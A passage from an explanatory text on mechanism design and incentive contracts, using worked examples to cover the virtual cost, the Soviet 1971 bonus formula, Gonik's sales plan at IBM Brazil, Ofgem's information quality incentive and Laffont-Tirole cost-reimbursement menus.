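The problem stays manageable because an extra unit always costs a high-cost division more than a low-cost one. Economists call this single crossing because the indifference curves of two types, drawn over output and payment, cross only once. Under this condition, if no type gains by imitating its nearest neighbours, none gains by imitating a more distant type. Laffont and Martimort warn that without it, the designer must consider every combination of binding constraints and soon has to use numerical methods. Michael Spence and James Mirrlees introduced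 the condition in the early 1970s. Mirrlees was studying income tax, where the government sees what people earn but not what they are able to earn, and his 1971 paper was also an early use of the calculus that follows.

Write U(θ) for the profit of a division with cost θ, and compare divisions with costs of 2.9 and 3.0. The first could take the second's contract and make the same units for 0.1 less each, so U(2.9) must exceed U(3.0) by at least 0.1 × q(3.0). The second could take the first's contract, so the difference can be at most 0.1 × q(2.9). Both can be true only if q(2.9) is at least as large as q(3.0). Output must therefore never rise with cost, which is the monotonicity condition. As the two costs move closer together, the bounds also show that profit falls at the rate q(θ) as cost rises. Since headquarters leaves the highest-cost type with nothing,

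U(θ) = ∫ q(x) dx, with x running from θ to 4.

This is the envelope formula. With two types, the rent was the cost gap multiplied by one output, and here it is a sum over the outputs of all the types with higher costs. Carroll also proves the converse, that for any output schedule satisfying monotonicity, payments calculated from this formula will lead every type to report truthfully.

Asking one more unit of type θ raises the rent of every type with a lower cost, and those have total probability F(θ). Headquarters gets the unit only when the cost is θ, which has density f(θ). Averaging over all types, its profit is the same as if it bought at a unit price of

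θ + F(θ)/f(θ),

known as the virtual cost, in Myerson's term. Headquarters should order until the value of one more unit equals this figure.

If every cost between 2 and 4 is equally likely, F(θ)/f(θ) is θ − 2. The virtual cost is then 2θ − 2, and the best output is 12 − 2θ.

| Unit cost | Virtual cost | Efficient output | Best output | Payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 28 | 12 |
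| 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 23 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

With the menu, headquarters nets about 18.7 on average, compared with 24.7 if it knew the cost and 18 if it paid whatever the division claimed. The menu's advantage over paying the claimed cost is much smaller than it was with two types.

Instead of asking the division for its cost, headquarters can post a price list that pays 6q − q²/4 − 4 for any quantity from 4 to 8 and let the division choose. Each extra unit adds less to the payment, from 3.75 for the fifth to 2.25 for the eighth, so a division stops when the next unit would pay less than it costs. By the taxation principle, which Guo and Shmaya (2025) use in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, a price list can replace any direct mechanism that doesn't rely on lotteries.

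Sometimes the formula's output schedule breaks monotonicity. Suppose the cost is 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50%. The middle type is rare, so its output brings in little but still raises the rent of the common low-cost type. The middle type's virtual cost is 7, while that of the highest-cost type is only 5. Headquarters would like to order 3 units from the middle type and 5 from the highest-cost one, but then the middle type would claim the higher cost. Its best option is to order the same amount from both, about 4.7 units. Economists call this adjustment ironing. It isn't needed if F(θ)/f(θ) rises with θ, as it does for most standard bell-shaped distributions.

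### Regulated firms and internal resources

In the best-known application, Baron and Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), a public regulator oversees a monopoly that knows its costs when the regulator does not. The regulator sets the price and a subsidy according to the cost the firm reports. It maximises a weighted sum of consumers' surplus and the firm's profit, while ensuring that the firm never makes a loss and cannot gain by misreporting. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, earlier work on regulation had assumed constraints, such as a guaranteed return above the market rate, without deriving them from the regulator's problem.

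The component example carries over if 10 − q is the price at which consumers buy q units. A regulator that cares only about consumers sets a price of 2 for a firm that reports a cost of 2, and a price of 6 for one that reports 4. The traditional advice was to set the price equal to the cost of one more unit. That is still right for the low-cost firm, but the high-cost firm's price should be well above its cost so that the low-cost firm gains less by imitating it. Marginal Revolution's blog post on the prize, *Roger Myerson, Nobel Laureate*, credits the paper with helping to disillusion many economists with the traditional rule. If the regulator values the firm's profit as much as consumers' surplus, it has no reason to set the higher price. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) shows that, under certain conditions, a simple price cap is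 best when the regulator cannot pay a subsidy.

Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982), in *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, applied this kind of analysis inside the firm. They objected that much of the recent work on allocating resources among divisions gave managers no reason to prefer one allocation to another. Headquarters could then simply ask managers what they knew, without the elaborate schemes in those papers. In their model, a manager wants more of the resource because she can then produce the same output with less effort. Headquarters sees neither her effort nor how productive the resource is in her division, so it can't tell a manager who needs more from one who wants to work less.

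When the firm has plenty of the resource, their best scheme is a schedule of transfer prices, the prices one part of a firm charges another. Each manager chooses a price from the schedule, and that choice determines how much of the resource she gets. Her pay is a fixed sum minus the charge. Suppose headquarters offers either 10 machine-hours at 5 each or 4 at 6 each. If each hour saves a manager effort worth 6 to her, she gains 10 from the first offer and nothing from the second, so she takes the first. If each hour saves her effort worth only 4, she loses 10 on the first and 8 on the second, so she takes the second, provided her fixed pay is high enough to keep her in the job. Headquarters learns from her choice how productive the resource is. If the firm might run short of the resource, the scheme is similar but more complicated.

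Rajan and Reichelstein (2004), in *A Perspective on "Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation"*, solve a version with a continuum of types and trace several lines of managerial accounting research back to the original paper. In related work, *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, Antle and Eppen find that a firm may do best to turn down investments that would return more than the cost of capital.

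In all these models, headquarters can attach any payment to each choice. The models also need changing if the division's cost depends on effort that headquarters cannot see.

### When headquarters has the wrong beliefs

The probability of each type affects which menu is best, but not whether the division is honest, because headquarters' beliefs don't change the division's profit from choosing 8 units for 24 or 4 units for 16. If headquarters thinks the two costs are equally likely when the chance of a low cost is really 20%, its menu nets 17.6 on average, while the best menu for the true odds would net 18.5.

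Leaving a type out of the menu because of a wrong belief costs far more. A headquarters that believes the chance of a low cost is 80% will offer only one contract, 8 units for a payment of 16. If the true chance is 20%, it nets 6.4 on average.

Mistakes about the costs themselves can be just as damaging, because the best menu leaves the high-cost division no margin above its cost. If the high cost is really 4.1, a high-cost division refuses both contracts and headquarters' average profit drops from 20 to 12. Adding 0.4 to both payments would have persuaded the division to accept and left an average profit of 19.6. Laffont and Martimort analyse a related case where headquarters is unsure what the division could earn elsewhere. Headquarters then pays the high-cost type somewhat more than its cost so that it accepts more often, and cuts that type's order further to hold down the rent. In practice,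 such a margin seems more valuable than getting the fourth unit exactly right. Carroll is sceptical of precise calculation in general, since a designer can rarely describe the situation in enough detail for an algorithm to use.

Another approach does not use probabilities. Guo and Shmaya measure a policy by its regret, the difference between what the regulator would have achieved with full information and what it actually achieves, and look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In the component example, the menu designed for equal odds has a regret of 8 if the cost is low and 2 if it is high. Reducing the high-cost order to about 2.7 units, and adjusting the payments to match, makes the regret about 5.4 in both cases. If the two costs are in fact equally likely, this more cautious menu still averages 19.6.

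Their own problem is much harder, because the firm privately knows its entire demand and cost curves. To minimise the worst case, a regulator that cares only about consumers should cap the firm's average revenue per unit. One that gives profit equal weight should subsidise each unit sold, up to a limit on the total subsidy. These rules are simpler than a menu built on virtual costs, and the regulator needs to know much less. But minimising the worst case is only one way to deal with ignorance, and a regulator with good data on similar firms would be giving up useful information.

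### Types that differ in several ways

A division usually knows more than one relevant fact. Suppose it makes two components, each worth 10q − q²/2 to headquarters, and the unit cost of each is independently 2 or 4. Headquarters could use the earlier menu twice and net 40. A joint menu nets 40.5, even though the components are unrelated.

| Unit costs | Order | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Both 2 | 8 of each | 48 |
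| One 2, one 4 | 8 of the cheap one, 5 of the expensive one | 42 |
| Both 4 | 3 of each | 24 |

Asking for more output from a division with two high costs raises the rent of all the other types, which make up three-quarters of cases. Asking a mixed division for more of its expensive component raises only the rent of a division with two low costs. Headquarters therefore cuts output most where both costs are high.

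Laffont and Martimort find, in a general model of this kind, that the answer changes if the two costs tend to be high or low together. If this tendency is strong enough, headquarters should order the same amount of an expensive component whether or not the other one is expensive too. They suggest this may help explain why some contracts between manufacturers and retailers are so simple, since a retailer knows both its own costs and the local demand.

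The contrast is sharper with a continuum of types. Suppose headquarters reduces every payment by a small amount ε. If the division has two unknown costs, the only types that drop out are those with both costs within roughly ε of the worst possible, a share of about ε². Headquarters saves ε on nearly all the rest, so for a small enough cut the saving outweighs the loss. Headquarters therefore always gains by excluding some types, which is not always true when only one cost is unknown. Mark Armstrong proved this in 1996. Jean-Charles Rochet and Philippe Choné later showed that the best menu in such models always gives some different types the same contract. With several unknowns, types have no natural order from best to worst, so the designer can't tell in advance which lies to guard against.

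### Outside options that depend on type

The examples so far assume that both types earn the same if they refuse. Often the low-cost division has better alternatives, because its low costs also attract other buyers. If it can earn 10 elsewhere, it will refuse a menu that gives it 8, and headquarters' average profit will fall from 20 to 8.

The best response depends on how good the alternative is. Laffont and Martimort distinguish five cases. In the component example, with the high-cost division's alternative still worth zero, they are as follows.

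| Low-cost division's alternative | Low-cost order | High-cost order | High-cost rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 to 12 | 8 | rises from 4 to 6 | 0 |
| 12 to 16 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 16 to 20 | rises from 8 to 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 to 25 | 10 | 6 | rises from 0 to 5 |

An alternative worth less than 8 changes nothing, because the low-cost division's rent already exceeds it. If the alternative is worth between 8 and 12, headquarters has to pay the low-cost division more in any case, so it has less reason to keep the high-cost division's order small. From 12 to 16, both orders are efficient.

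Above 16, the contract that keeps the low-cost division is so generous that a high-cost division would want it too. Headquarters deters this by making the order larger than is efficient, because each extra unit costs the high-cost division 2 more than it costs the low-cost one. The tenth unit costs 2 to make and is worth only 0.5 to headquarters. Tracy Lewis and David Sappington, who studied regulated firms whose fixed costs are high when their unit costs are low, called this reversal countervailing incentives. With a continuum of types, the incentives to overstate and understate costs can offset each other across a middle range of types, which then all get the same contract. This is one explanation for inflexible rules.

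Dupuit also believed that railways made first class too luxurious, for the same reason that they left third class without roofs. In Carroll's basic model he would be wrong, because the best option is never distorted. Carroll adds that this result depends on what the passengers could do instead. In the component example, headquarters orders too much only if the low-cost division can earn more than 16 elsewhere. If the division can earn more than 25, headquarters does better to let it go and buy 6 units for 24 from the high-cost type.

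## Paying people according to their own forecasts

If a salesperson's bonus depends on both her forecast and her actual sales, she is in effect choosing from a menu of contracts, because each forecast comes with its own pay schedule. The sales vice-president in Jensen's beverage company faced a badly designed menu, in which a lower forecast gave him a better schedule however much he then sold. A designer can instead set the schedules so that each forecast is the best choice only for someone who expects to reach it.

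Jensen's remedy was to take the forecast out of the pay formula. That removes the reason to lie, but it also leaves nobody with a reason to forecast carefully. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, considered the same remedy for Soviet factories and thought it would be adequate only where there was nothing to coordinate. When one factory's output is another's input, planners have to know in advance roughly who will produce what, because a shortage can be a disaster and an unexpected surplus is close to worthless.

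### The Soviet formula of 1971

Under the older Soviet system a factory earned its bonus by beating a target, so its manager argued for a low one. A reform that began in 1971 let the manager choose the target and made the bonus depend on the choice. The reform worked in three stages.

1. The planners announce a provisional target, a provisional bonus for meeting it, and three rates, α, β and γ.
2. The manager sets her own target. Each unit above the provisional target adds β to her planned bonus, and each unit below it takes β away.
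3. After production, each unit above her own target adds α, and each unit short of it costs her γ.

Her final bonus is therefore

provisional bonus + β × (own target − provisional target) + α × (excess) − γ × (shortfall).

The rates must satisfy α < β < γ. If α were larger than β, she would do better to promise little and then produce more. If γ were smaller than β, she would promise far more than she could make, because she would lose less for each missing unit than she had earned by promising it.

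In this example, the rates are 0.7, 1 and 1.3, the provisional target is 100 and the provisional bonus is zero. A manager who knows what her factory will produce faces the following bonuses.

| Actual output | Own target 100 | Own target 120 | Own target 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −6 | −12 |
| 120 | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| 140 | 28 | 34 | 40 |

If she is sure she will produce 120, she earns a bonus of 20 by setting that as her target, and 14 by setting 100 or 140. In every row, the honest target pays the most. The bonus also rises down every column, so once she has set a target, she still earns more by producing more.

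Usually she is unsure. Consider what happens if she raises her target by one unit. The planned bonus goes up by β. If output ends up above the target, one unit no longer counts as excess, so she gives up α and is better off by β − α. If output falls short, she is missing one more unit, which costs her γ, and she is worse off by γ − β. Let P be the probability that output reaches the target. She should keep raising the target until the expected gain and loss are equal:

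P × (β − α) = (1 − P) × (γ − β), which gives P = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With 0.7, 1 and 1.3, this is 0.3/0.6, or one half, so she chooses the median, the level that output is as likely to exceed as to miss. If her output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 140, she forecasts 120.

But the expected bonus changes little near the best target. In that example she expects a bonus of 17 from a target of 120, 16.25 from 110 or 130, and 14 from 100 or 140. An error of 10 costs her less than 5% of the expected bonus, so a manager with some other reason to misstate her forecast slightly would lose little by doing so.

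### Choosing the rates

Weitzman's rule bases the rates on what the factory's output is worth to the people who depend on it. β should be proportional to the value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of a unit delivered without being promised, and γ to the harm done when a promised unit is not delivered. The manager then chooses the target that is best for the economy, provided the planners treat it as the amount they will get.

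If the factory makes bearings, a missing bearing may stop a tractor line. With γ at 2.2 and the other rates unchanged, P rises to 1.2/1.5, or 80%. The manager who expects between 100 and 140 now promises 108. The tractor plant is promised fewer bearings but is more likely to get them. Weitzman expected γ to be high for raw materials and basic parts, because shortages of these cause other shortages later in production.

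The promise becomes even more reliable if she can make up a shortfall by working overtime. Suppose overtime costs her the equivalent of 1.3 per unit. That is less than the penalty of 2.2, so she will always make up the shortfall. She therefore treats a shortfall as costing 1.3 per unit when she chooses a target, and goes back to promising 120. Half the time she will need overtime to reach it. When effort matters in this way, the rates must equal the social values and costs, not just be proportional to them as before. Otherwise she will do too much or too little extra work.

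A manager who dislikes risk sets a lower target. In the original example, a target of 120 leaves her with −6 if output is 100, whereas a target of 100 guarantees that she loses nothing. A manager who cared only about the worst case would therefore choose 100. Planners who do not know how cautious a manager is can infer only that the probability of her meeting the target is at least P. They could change the gap between α and β to compensate, but they would need to know her attitude to risk to choose the right gap.

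Under the formula, the manager still gains from a low provisional target. In the example, a target of 90 instead of 100 is worth 10 to her, whatever she then forecasts, so when the planners set it, she wants them to underestimate what her factory can produce. If they raise provisional targets after good years, she also has a reason to hold back output. The reform reduced this problem by fixing the numbers for five years at a time.

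Weitzman could say little about the scheme's results. It was compulsory, but he had seen reports that some enterprises struggled to understand it and that some planners were unsure how strictly to apply it when circumstances changed. The official standards required γ to be at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below it. He found no sign that anyone had worked out what the rates should be for a particular product. A planner who used the minimum gap on both sides would get a median forecast from every factory, including those whose customers could not cope with a shortage half the time.

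### Percentiles, averages and probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a payment, based on a forecast and the eventual outcome, that a forecaster expects to be highest when she reports what she believes. The Soviet formula is one, as long as the planners understand which of her beliefs they are asking for. Because the formula is made of straight lines that meet at the target, it leads her to report a percentile of her probability distribution for the outcome, and the firm may need a different number.

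A sales territory might have an 80% chance of selling 100 units and a 20% chance that a large customer signs and raises sales to 150. The median is then 100 and the average is 110. Under the rates of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, the salesperson forecasts the median. If the firm adds up the forecasts from fifty such territories, it will plan for 5,000 units, although it should expect to sell 5,500.

To get the average, the firm can use a quadratic rule. Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, describes a sales bonus of this form:

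pay = f₀ + f₁x + f₂(2Fx − F²),

where F is the forecast, x is actual sales and the other terms are constants that the firm chooses, with f₂ positive. If the salesperson expects average sales of μ, the only part of her expected pay that depends on the forecast is f₂(2Fμ − F²). This is largest when F equals μ, and a forecast that is off by d costs her f₂ × d² on average.

In this example, f₀ is −100, f₁ is zero and f₂ is 0.01. In the territory just described, a forecast of 110 pays −1 if sales are 100 and 109 if they are 150, which averages 21. A forecast of 100 pays 0 or 100, and a forecast of 120 pays −4 or 116. Both average 20. The firm can add a fixed sum so that she never owes it money.

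The same rule works for probabilities. Let x be 1 if a product launches on time and 0 if it does not, and let F be the probability that the project manager states. If f₀ and f₁ are zero and f₂ is $1,000, a manager who believes the chance is 70% expects $490 from saying so, and $450 from saying either 50% or 90%. Under a simpler rule that paid her in proportion to the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she would expect the most from saying 100%.

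Sometimes a firm needs more than a single-number forecast. For example, how much stock it should hold depends on how widely sales might vary as well as on their average. *Compensation Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand* has salespeople report the whole distribution of possible sales. It shows that if salespeople differ in how precise their forecasts are, and effort doesn't affect that precision, the firm can get them to reveal how precise their forecasts are and to work as hard as it wants. However, pay may fall as sales rise, which could give salespeople a reason to hold sales back. The model avoids this problem by assuming that they don't see how sales are going until they have finished their work, which seems a strong assumption for a sales force.

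### Gonik's plan at IBM Brazil

In 1978, Gonik described in the *Harvard Business Review* a pay plan for salespeople with the same form as the Soviet formula. He had introduced it in IBM's Brazilian operations to pay people for what they sold, reward effort in difficult territories, and get fresh information from the field.

Each salesperson submits a forecast. If sales match it, pay rises at a fixed rate with the amount sold. Each unit sold above the forecast adds less than that rate, and each unit of shortfall reduces pay by more. To allow for differences between territories, the plan measures both forecast and sales as a percentage of the person's quota. Someone with a quota of 200 who forecasts and sells 240 does as well as someone with a quota of 100 who forecasts and sells 120. Each of them would like a lower quota, as with the Soviet provisional target.

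Gonik reported that the plan worked well, but he had designed it himself. Chen analysed the idea with a model in which sales are the sum of the salesperson's effort, the state of her market and random noise. Only she knows whether the market is strong or weak. The firm must decide how much to produce before it sees the sales, so her forecast helps it plan production as well as set her pay.

He compared Gonik's plan with a menu of two straight-line contracts, each with its own salary and commission. He worked out the best version of each for 81 combinations of market conditions, noise, production cost and risk aversion. Gonik's plan earned the firm an average of 4.27% less than the menu. A single straight-line contract, which gave the firm no information about the market, earned 3.97% less than Gonik's plan. The menu earned 8.82% less than a firm could earn if it saw both the market and the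 salesperson's effort.

In Chen's model, the firm can still learn from a salesperson's forecast under Gonik's plan which market she faces, so the forecasts are not the problem. A salesperson who dislikes risk shades her forecast, but she shades it by the same amount in either market, and the firm can work out that amount.

Gonik's plan did worse because it gets the same effort from everyone. A salesperson's effort depends on the rate she earns along the main line, which is the same in strong and weak markets. The menu offers a high commission in strong markets and a low one in weak markets. Like the high-cost division's small order, the low commission reduces the rent of a salesperson who could pass off a strong market as a weak one.

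How much the firm cuts the weak-market commission depends on the values used in Chen's formula. With the values he chose, the commission is zero in all 81 cases, so under the best menu the firm pays a flat salary in weak markets and gets no selling effort there. Few sales managers would accept that. The menu's advantage also shrinks as the two kinds of market become more alike.

Chen also grants that Gonik's plan is simpler to run. For a new territory, the firm has to set only a quota, while a menu requires a salary and a commission for each state the market might be in. He tried making Gonik's plan more flexible with the quadratic formula, under which the commission rises with the forecast. In his preliminary calculations, this closed little of the gap between the plan and the menu, because the formula offers salespeople an endless range of contracts when the firm needs only two.

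### Ofgem's information quality incentive

The Soviet formula works for costs as well as for output. Weitzman's example was a government that hires a firm to build a pilot nuclear reactor and wants an early, honest estimate of the cost. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, used a related scheme for more than a decade.

Ofgem oversees the companies that own Britain's gas pipes and power lines, which are monopolies in their areas. Every few years it sets each company a spending allowance. A company that spends less keeps a share of the saving, and one that spends more bears a share of the excess. Customers receive or pay the rest. Each company therefore gains if it can persuade Ofgem that its work will be expensive.

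Frontier Economics' *Output 2* (2014), a report for New Zealand's electricity networks, describes how the scheme began. Before the five-year settlement that started in April 2005, Britain's local electricity networks forecast increases in investment of up to 40% between them. They had also spent nearly 12% less than their allowances in the first three years of the previous settlement. Ofgem responded with a matrix that linked each company's terms to its forecast, and later named it the information quality incentive. A company with a higher forecast gets a larger allowance but a smaller upfront payment and a smaller share of any saving.

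Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) ("totex" is total expenditure) reprints the version for gas and electricity transmission. The table below shows part of it. All amounts are percentages of Ofgem's estimate of the efficient cost, so they can also be read as £ million on a £100 million programme.

| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's share of savings and overspending | 50% | 47.5% | 45% |
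| Allowance | 100 | 102.5 | 105 |
| Upfront payment | 2.50 | 1.19 | −0.25 |
| Score if it spends 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| Score if it spends 110 | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 |
| Score if it spends 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 |

The score is the company's share of the gap between allowance and spending, plus the upfront payment. A company that forecasts 120 and spends 110 scores 0.45 × (105 − 110) − 0.25 = −2.50. If it had forecast 110, it would have scored −2.38. In every row, the company scores highest when its forecast matches what it spends, and spending less always improves the score.

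The upfront payment makes an honest forecast the most profitable one. Ofgem set the allowance by giving its own estimate a weight of 75% and the company's forecast a weight of 25%, so a higher forecast brought the company more money. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) illustrated the effect in its ruling on an appeal, *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015), using the matrix for local electricity networks. Without the upfront payment, a company that expected to spend 100 would gain 3.4 by forecasting 130 and nothing by forecasting 100. With the payment, it would gain 1.7 by forecasting 100 and lose 0.6 by forecasting 130. Ofgem later showed that it could have produced identical scores by dropping the 25% weight and adjusting the upfront payments.

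### Why honesty won by so little

The margin in the table is 0.12. On a £1 billion programme, a company that overstated its costs by £100 million would lose about £1.25 million. If it cut its actual spending by £100 million, it would gain nearly £50 million.

The margin is small because each extra point on the forecast lowers the company's share of savings by only a quarter of a percentage point. This makes the matrix a quadratic scoring rule, in which a forecast that is off by d points costs the company 0.00125 × d². In 2018 Ofgem considered a stronger matrix that lowered the share by a full percentage point for each point of forecast, which would make lying four times as expensive. But the share would then range from 80% for a company that forecasts 70 to 20% for one that forecasts 130, and the second company would have little reason to control its costs even if its forecast were honest.

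Caution alone can outweigh such a small margin. Frontier Economics gives the example of a company that thinks its costs are equally likely to be 100 or 120. Under the matrix for local electricity networks in 2010–15, an honest forecast of 110 would score 2.25 or −6.75, and a forecast of 120 would score 1.50 or −6.50. The higher forecast scores 0.25 less on average, but a company that dislikes risk may still prefer it because the range of outcomes is narrower.

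A company can gain more by influencing Ofgem's own estimate than it loses by giving a false forecast, because all the scores depend on that estimate, just as a Soviet bonus depended on the provisional target. Suppose a company expects to spend 110 but, by forecasting 120, it persuades Ofgem to raise the estimate from 100 to 101. Its score rises from −2.38 to about −2.00. One point on the estimate is worth several times the penalty for the false forecast. Frontier Economics recommends that a regulator form its estimate independently and limit the chances to resubmit, but notes that British regulators have found it hard to make good estimates without looking at the companies' figures. Ofgem further weakened the incentive to forecast honestly when it changed the matrix for local electricity networks after the companies had submitted their forecasts.

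### The forecasting record

The early signs were encouraging. In the settlement that began in 2005, companies' forecasts were as much as 35% above Ofgem's estimates. In the next settlement, the largest gap was about 12%, and two companies forecast less than Ofgem did. Frontier Economics describes the scheme as a qualified success and says companies put more work into their forecasts.

However, forecasts can move closer to Ofgem's without becoming more accurate. Companies may have become better at guessing or influencing the regulator's number. They also kept spending well below their allowances, by up to 18% in the first of the two periods and, in several cases, by more than that in the first year of the second. For the settlement that began in 2015, five groups of local electricity networks had forecasts between 3.8% and 13.4% above Ofgem's estimates, according to the CMA's figures.

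In 2018 Ofgem compared companies' forecasts with what they then expected to spend by the end of the RIIO-1 settlements. The forecasts were too high in all four sectors.

| Sector | Forecasts above expected cost |
|---|---|
| Gas distribution | 22% |
| Electricity transmission | 20% |
| Electricity distribution | 10% |
| Gas transmission | 3% |

Ofgem's two explanations were that companies may have submitted forecasts they knew to be high, or may have found ways to work more efficiently afterwards. The matrix was supposed to encourage the second, since a company gains by beating even an honest forecast.

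The direction of the errors favours the first explanation, at least in part. An honest forecast should already include the savings a company expects to make, and Frontier Economics points out that unbiased forecasts should turn out too low about as often as too high. But companies in one sector face many of the same surprises, such as cheaper materials or weaker demand, which could push all their costs down together. The expected costs were also partly forecasts, and in electricity distribution only two of the eight years had passed.

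Ofgem also fast-tracked companies with convincing plans, giving them an early settlement and, in electricity distribution, an upfront reward of 2.5% of total expenditure. In that sector, fast-tracked companies' forecasts were 1% above expected cost, compared with 14% for the others. In electricity transmission, the figures were 14% and 23%. The prospect of the reward may have made companies more honest, but Ofgem chose those whose plans looked sound, so their forecasts would probably have been more accurate anyway.

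None of this is strong evidence against scoring rules themselves. A company lost little money by giving a false forecast and could gain a lot by moving Ofgem's estimate, so high forecasts are roughly what the theory would predict.

### The alternatives, and what Ofgem uses now

Ofgem weighed three options in 2018. One was the stronger matrix, which it would publish in advance and simplify by dropping the 25% weight.

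Another example came from Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. Under Ofwat's own matrix for 2010–15, a company that spent 110 scored −2.75 if it had honestly forecast 110, and −3.00 if it had forecast 100 or 120. Ofwat's newer scheme had no upfront payment. A company with a low forecast kept a larger share of any saving, and one with a high forecast bore a larger share of any overspending. As a result, a company could do better by forecasting less than it expected to spend. If it spent 110, it lost 5 with a forecast of 100 and 6 with a forecast of 110. If it spent 90, it gained 6.5 with a forecast of 80 and 6 with a forecast of 90.

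This rewards low forecasts, whether or not they are true. Within the range of Ofwat's table, a company can never do better than by forecasting 80, whatever it expects to spend. Its only reason not to is the fear that the regulator will use the forecast to cut its allowance. Ofgem recognised this problem and asked companies whether they would submit demanding forecasts under such a scheme.

The remaining option would set the company's share without using its forecast. Ofgem would divide each company's costs into those it could estimate independently and those it could not. In Ofgem's example, a company has £600 million of the first kind, with a share of 50%, and £400 million of the second kind, with a share of zero, so its overall share is 30%. Companies would bear more risk where the regulator was better informed, and would have a reason to justify their costs with outside evidence.

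The current arrangements are closest to this last option. For the gas networks and electricity transmission from April 2026 to March 2031, Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) sets each company's share based partly on how confident Ofgem is in its own cost estimates. The share is 39% in gas transmission and, according to the consultancy Oxera (2025), 50% in gas distribution. In electricity transmission, the share changes in steps with the size of the over- or underspend. According to Oxera, Ofgem's draft proposed shares between zero and 25% for electricity transmission, compared with 33–49% in the previous settlement. The final decision set higher shares than the draft.

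Ofgem now uses a separate business plan incentive to deal with hidden information. It checks that a plan meets minimum requirements, then assesses its costs and quality. It rewards plans that offer customers more value than usual or help it set better terms, and penalises poor or inefficient ones. Oxera reports that in Ofgem's draft decisions, five companies earned rewards and three faced penalties, ranging from a penalty of 12.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of return on regulated equity to a reward of 42.4.

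A planning document by Ofgem (2024) covers both incentives in a chapter called "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives", but the sharing rule alone no longer rewards truth. When a gas distributor keeps half of any saving, each extra £1 million it persuades Ofgem to allow is worth £500,000 to it. Whether it tells the truth therefore depends on how well Ofgem can judge its plan. Across the three sectors, Ofgem allowed 85% of the core spending that companies asked for, and 84% in the previous round. A company that expects a cut of about 15% has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

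## Writing contracts when effort is hidden as well as information

When a gas network spends less than its allowance, Ofgem cannot tell whether the managers worked hard to cut costs or the network was already cheap to run. The payment rules must therefore let a company keep enough of its savings to make cutting costs worthwhile, but stop one that was already cheap to run from earning the same reward without effort.

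The two most common contracts each solve half of this problem. Under a fixed price, the contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it has a reason to economise. But the price must be high enough for a contractor with a hard job, so one with an easy job gets a windfall. Reimbursing the contractor's costs removes the windfall, but also the reason to economise. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, worked out the best compromise between the two.

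### A cost made of luck and work

In their model, the final cost is the contractor's type, β, minus its effort, e. The type is the baseline cost, which is what the job would cost if the contractor did nothing to economise. Effort is the amount the contractor cuts from that. The buyer sees the final cost but not β or e.

Suppose the baseline cost is equally likely to be 100 or 105 thousand dollars. The contractor can cut it by e thousand dollars, but needs e²/20 thousand in compensation for the effort. Cutting one more dollar then requires e/10 of a dollar in compensation, so cuts are worthwhile up to 10 thousand, for which the contractor needs 5 thousand. A buyer who knew the baseline would pay 95 thousand for the easy job, with the baseline of 100 (a final cost of 90 plus 5 for the effort), and 100 thousand for the hard one.

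A buyer who does not know the baseline does best by offering a choice between a fixed price of 96.25 and a contract with a target cost of 100 and a fee of 1.25. Under the target-cost contract, the buyer reimburses the cost, so it keeps any saving below 100, and it pays the fee only if the cost does not exceed 100.

With a baseline of 105, the contractor takes the target contract and cuts costs by 5. That effort costs it 1.25, which the fee covers. Under the fixed price, it would lose 3.75 even if it cut costs by 10. With a baseline of 100, it could take the target contract, do nothing and keep the 1.25 fee. It would earn the same under the fixed price (96.25 − 90 − 5 = 1.25), so raising that price by a few dollars would make the fixed price the better choice.

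| Policy | Payment if baseline is 100 | Payment if baseline is 105 | Average outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows the baseline | 95 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Best menu | 96.25 | 101.25 | 98.75 |
| One fixed price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost reimbursement | 100 | 105 | 102.5 |

The buyer asks for a cut of only 5 on the hard job for the same reason that headquarters ordered too little from the high-cost division. A target of 99 would require a cut of 6 and reduce the payment for the hard job by 0.45. But a contractor with the easy job could meet that target by cutting only 1, so its rent would rise by 0.50.

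### The effort condition

If the baseline can take any value in a range, the method for a continuum of types applies. Let ψ(e) be the contractor's cost of effort, with F and f defined as before but for the baseline β. For a buyer who cares only about its outlay, the best effort satisfies

ψ′(e) = 1 − (F(β)/f(β)) × ψ″(e).

The left side is the contractor's cost of cutting one more dollar, and the 1 is the dollar saved. With full information, the two would be equal.

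The last term is the effect on rents. A contractor whose baseline is a dollar lower can reach the same final cost with a dollar less effort, which saves it about ψ′(e). Asking type β for more effort increases that saving at the rate ψ″(e), and the buyer must let every contractor with a lower baseline keep the increase. The ratio F(β)/f(β) weights this rent as it did in the virtual cost. For the lowest baseline F is zero, so that contractor makes the full efficient effort under a fixed price. In Laffont and Tirole's version, the regulator also values the firm's profit and objects to paying it only because taxes are costly to raise, so the last term is multiplied by a fraction.

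If every baseline from 100 to 105 is equally likely, the best effort falls steadily from 10 to 5 as the baseline rises. The buyer can obtain this effort with a menu in which the contractor announces a cost, receives a fee, and then bears a share of any overrun or keeps the same share of any saving.

| Baseline | Announced cost | Fee | Contractor's share of overruns and savings |
|---|---|---|---|
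| 100 | 90 | 8.75 | 100% |
| 102.5 | 95 | 4.38 | 75% |
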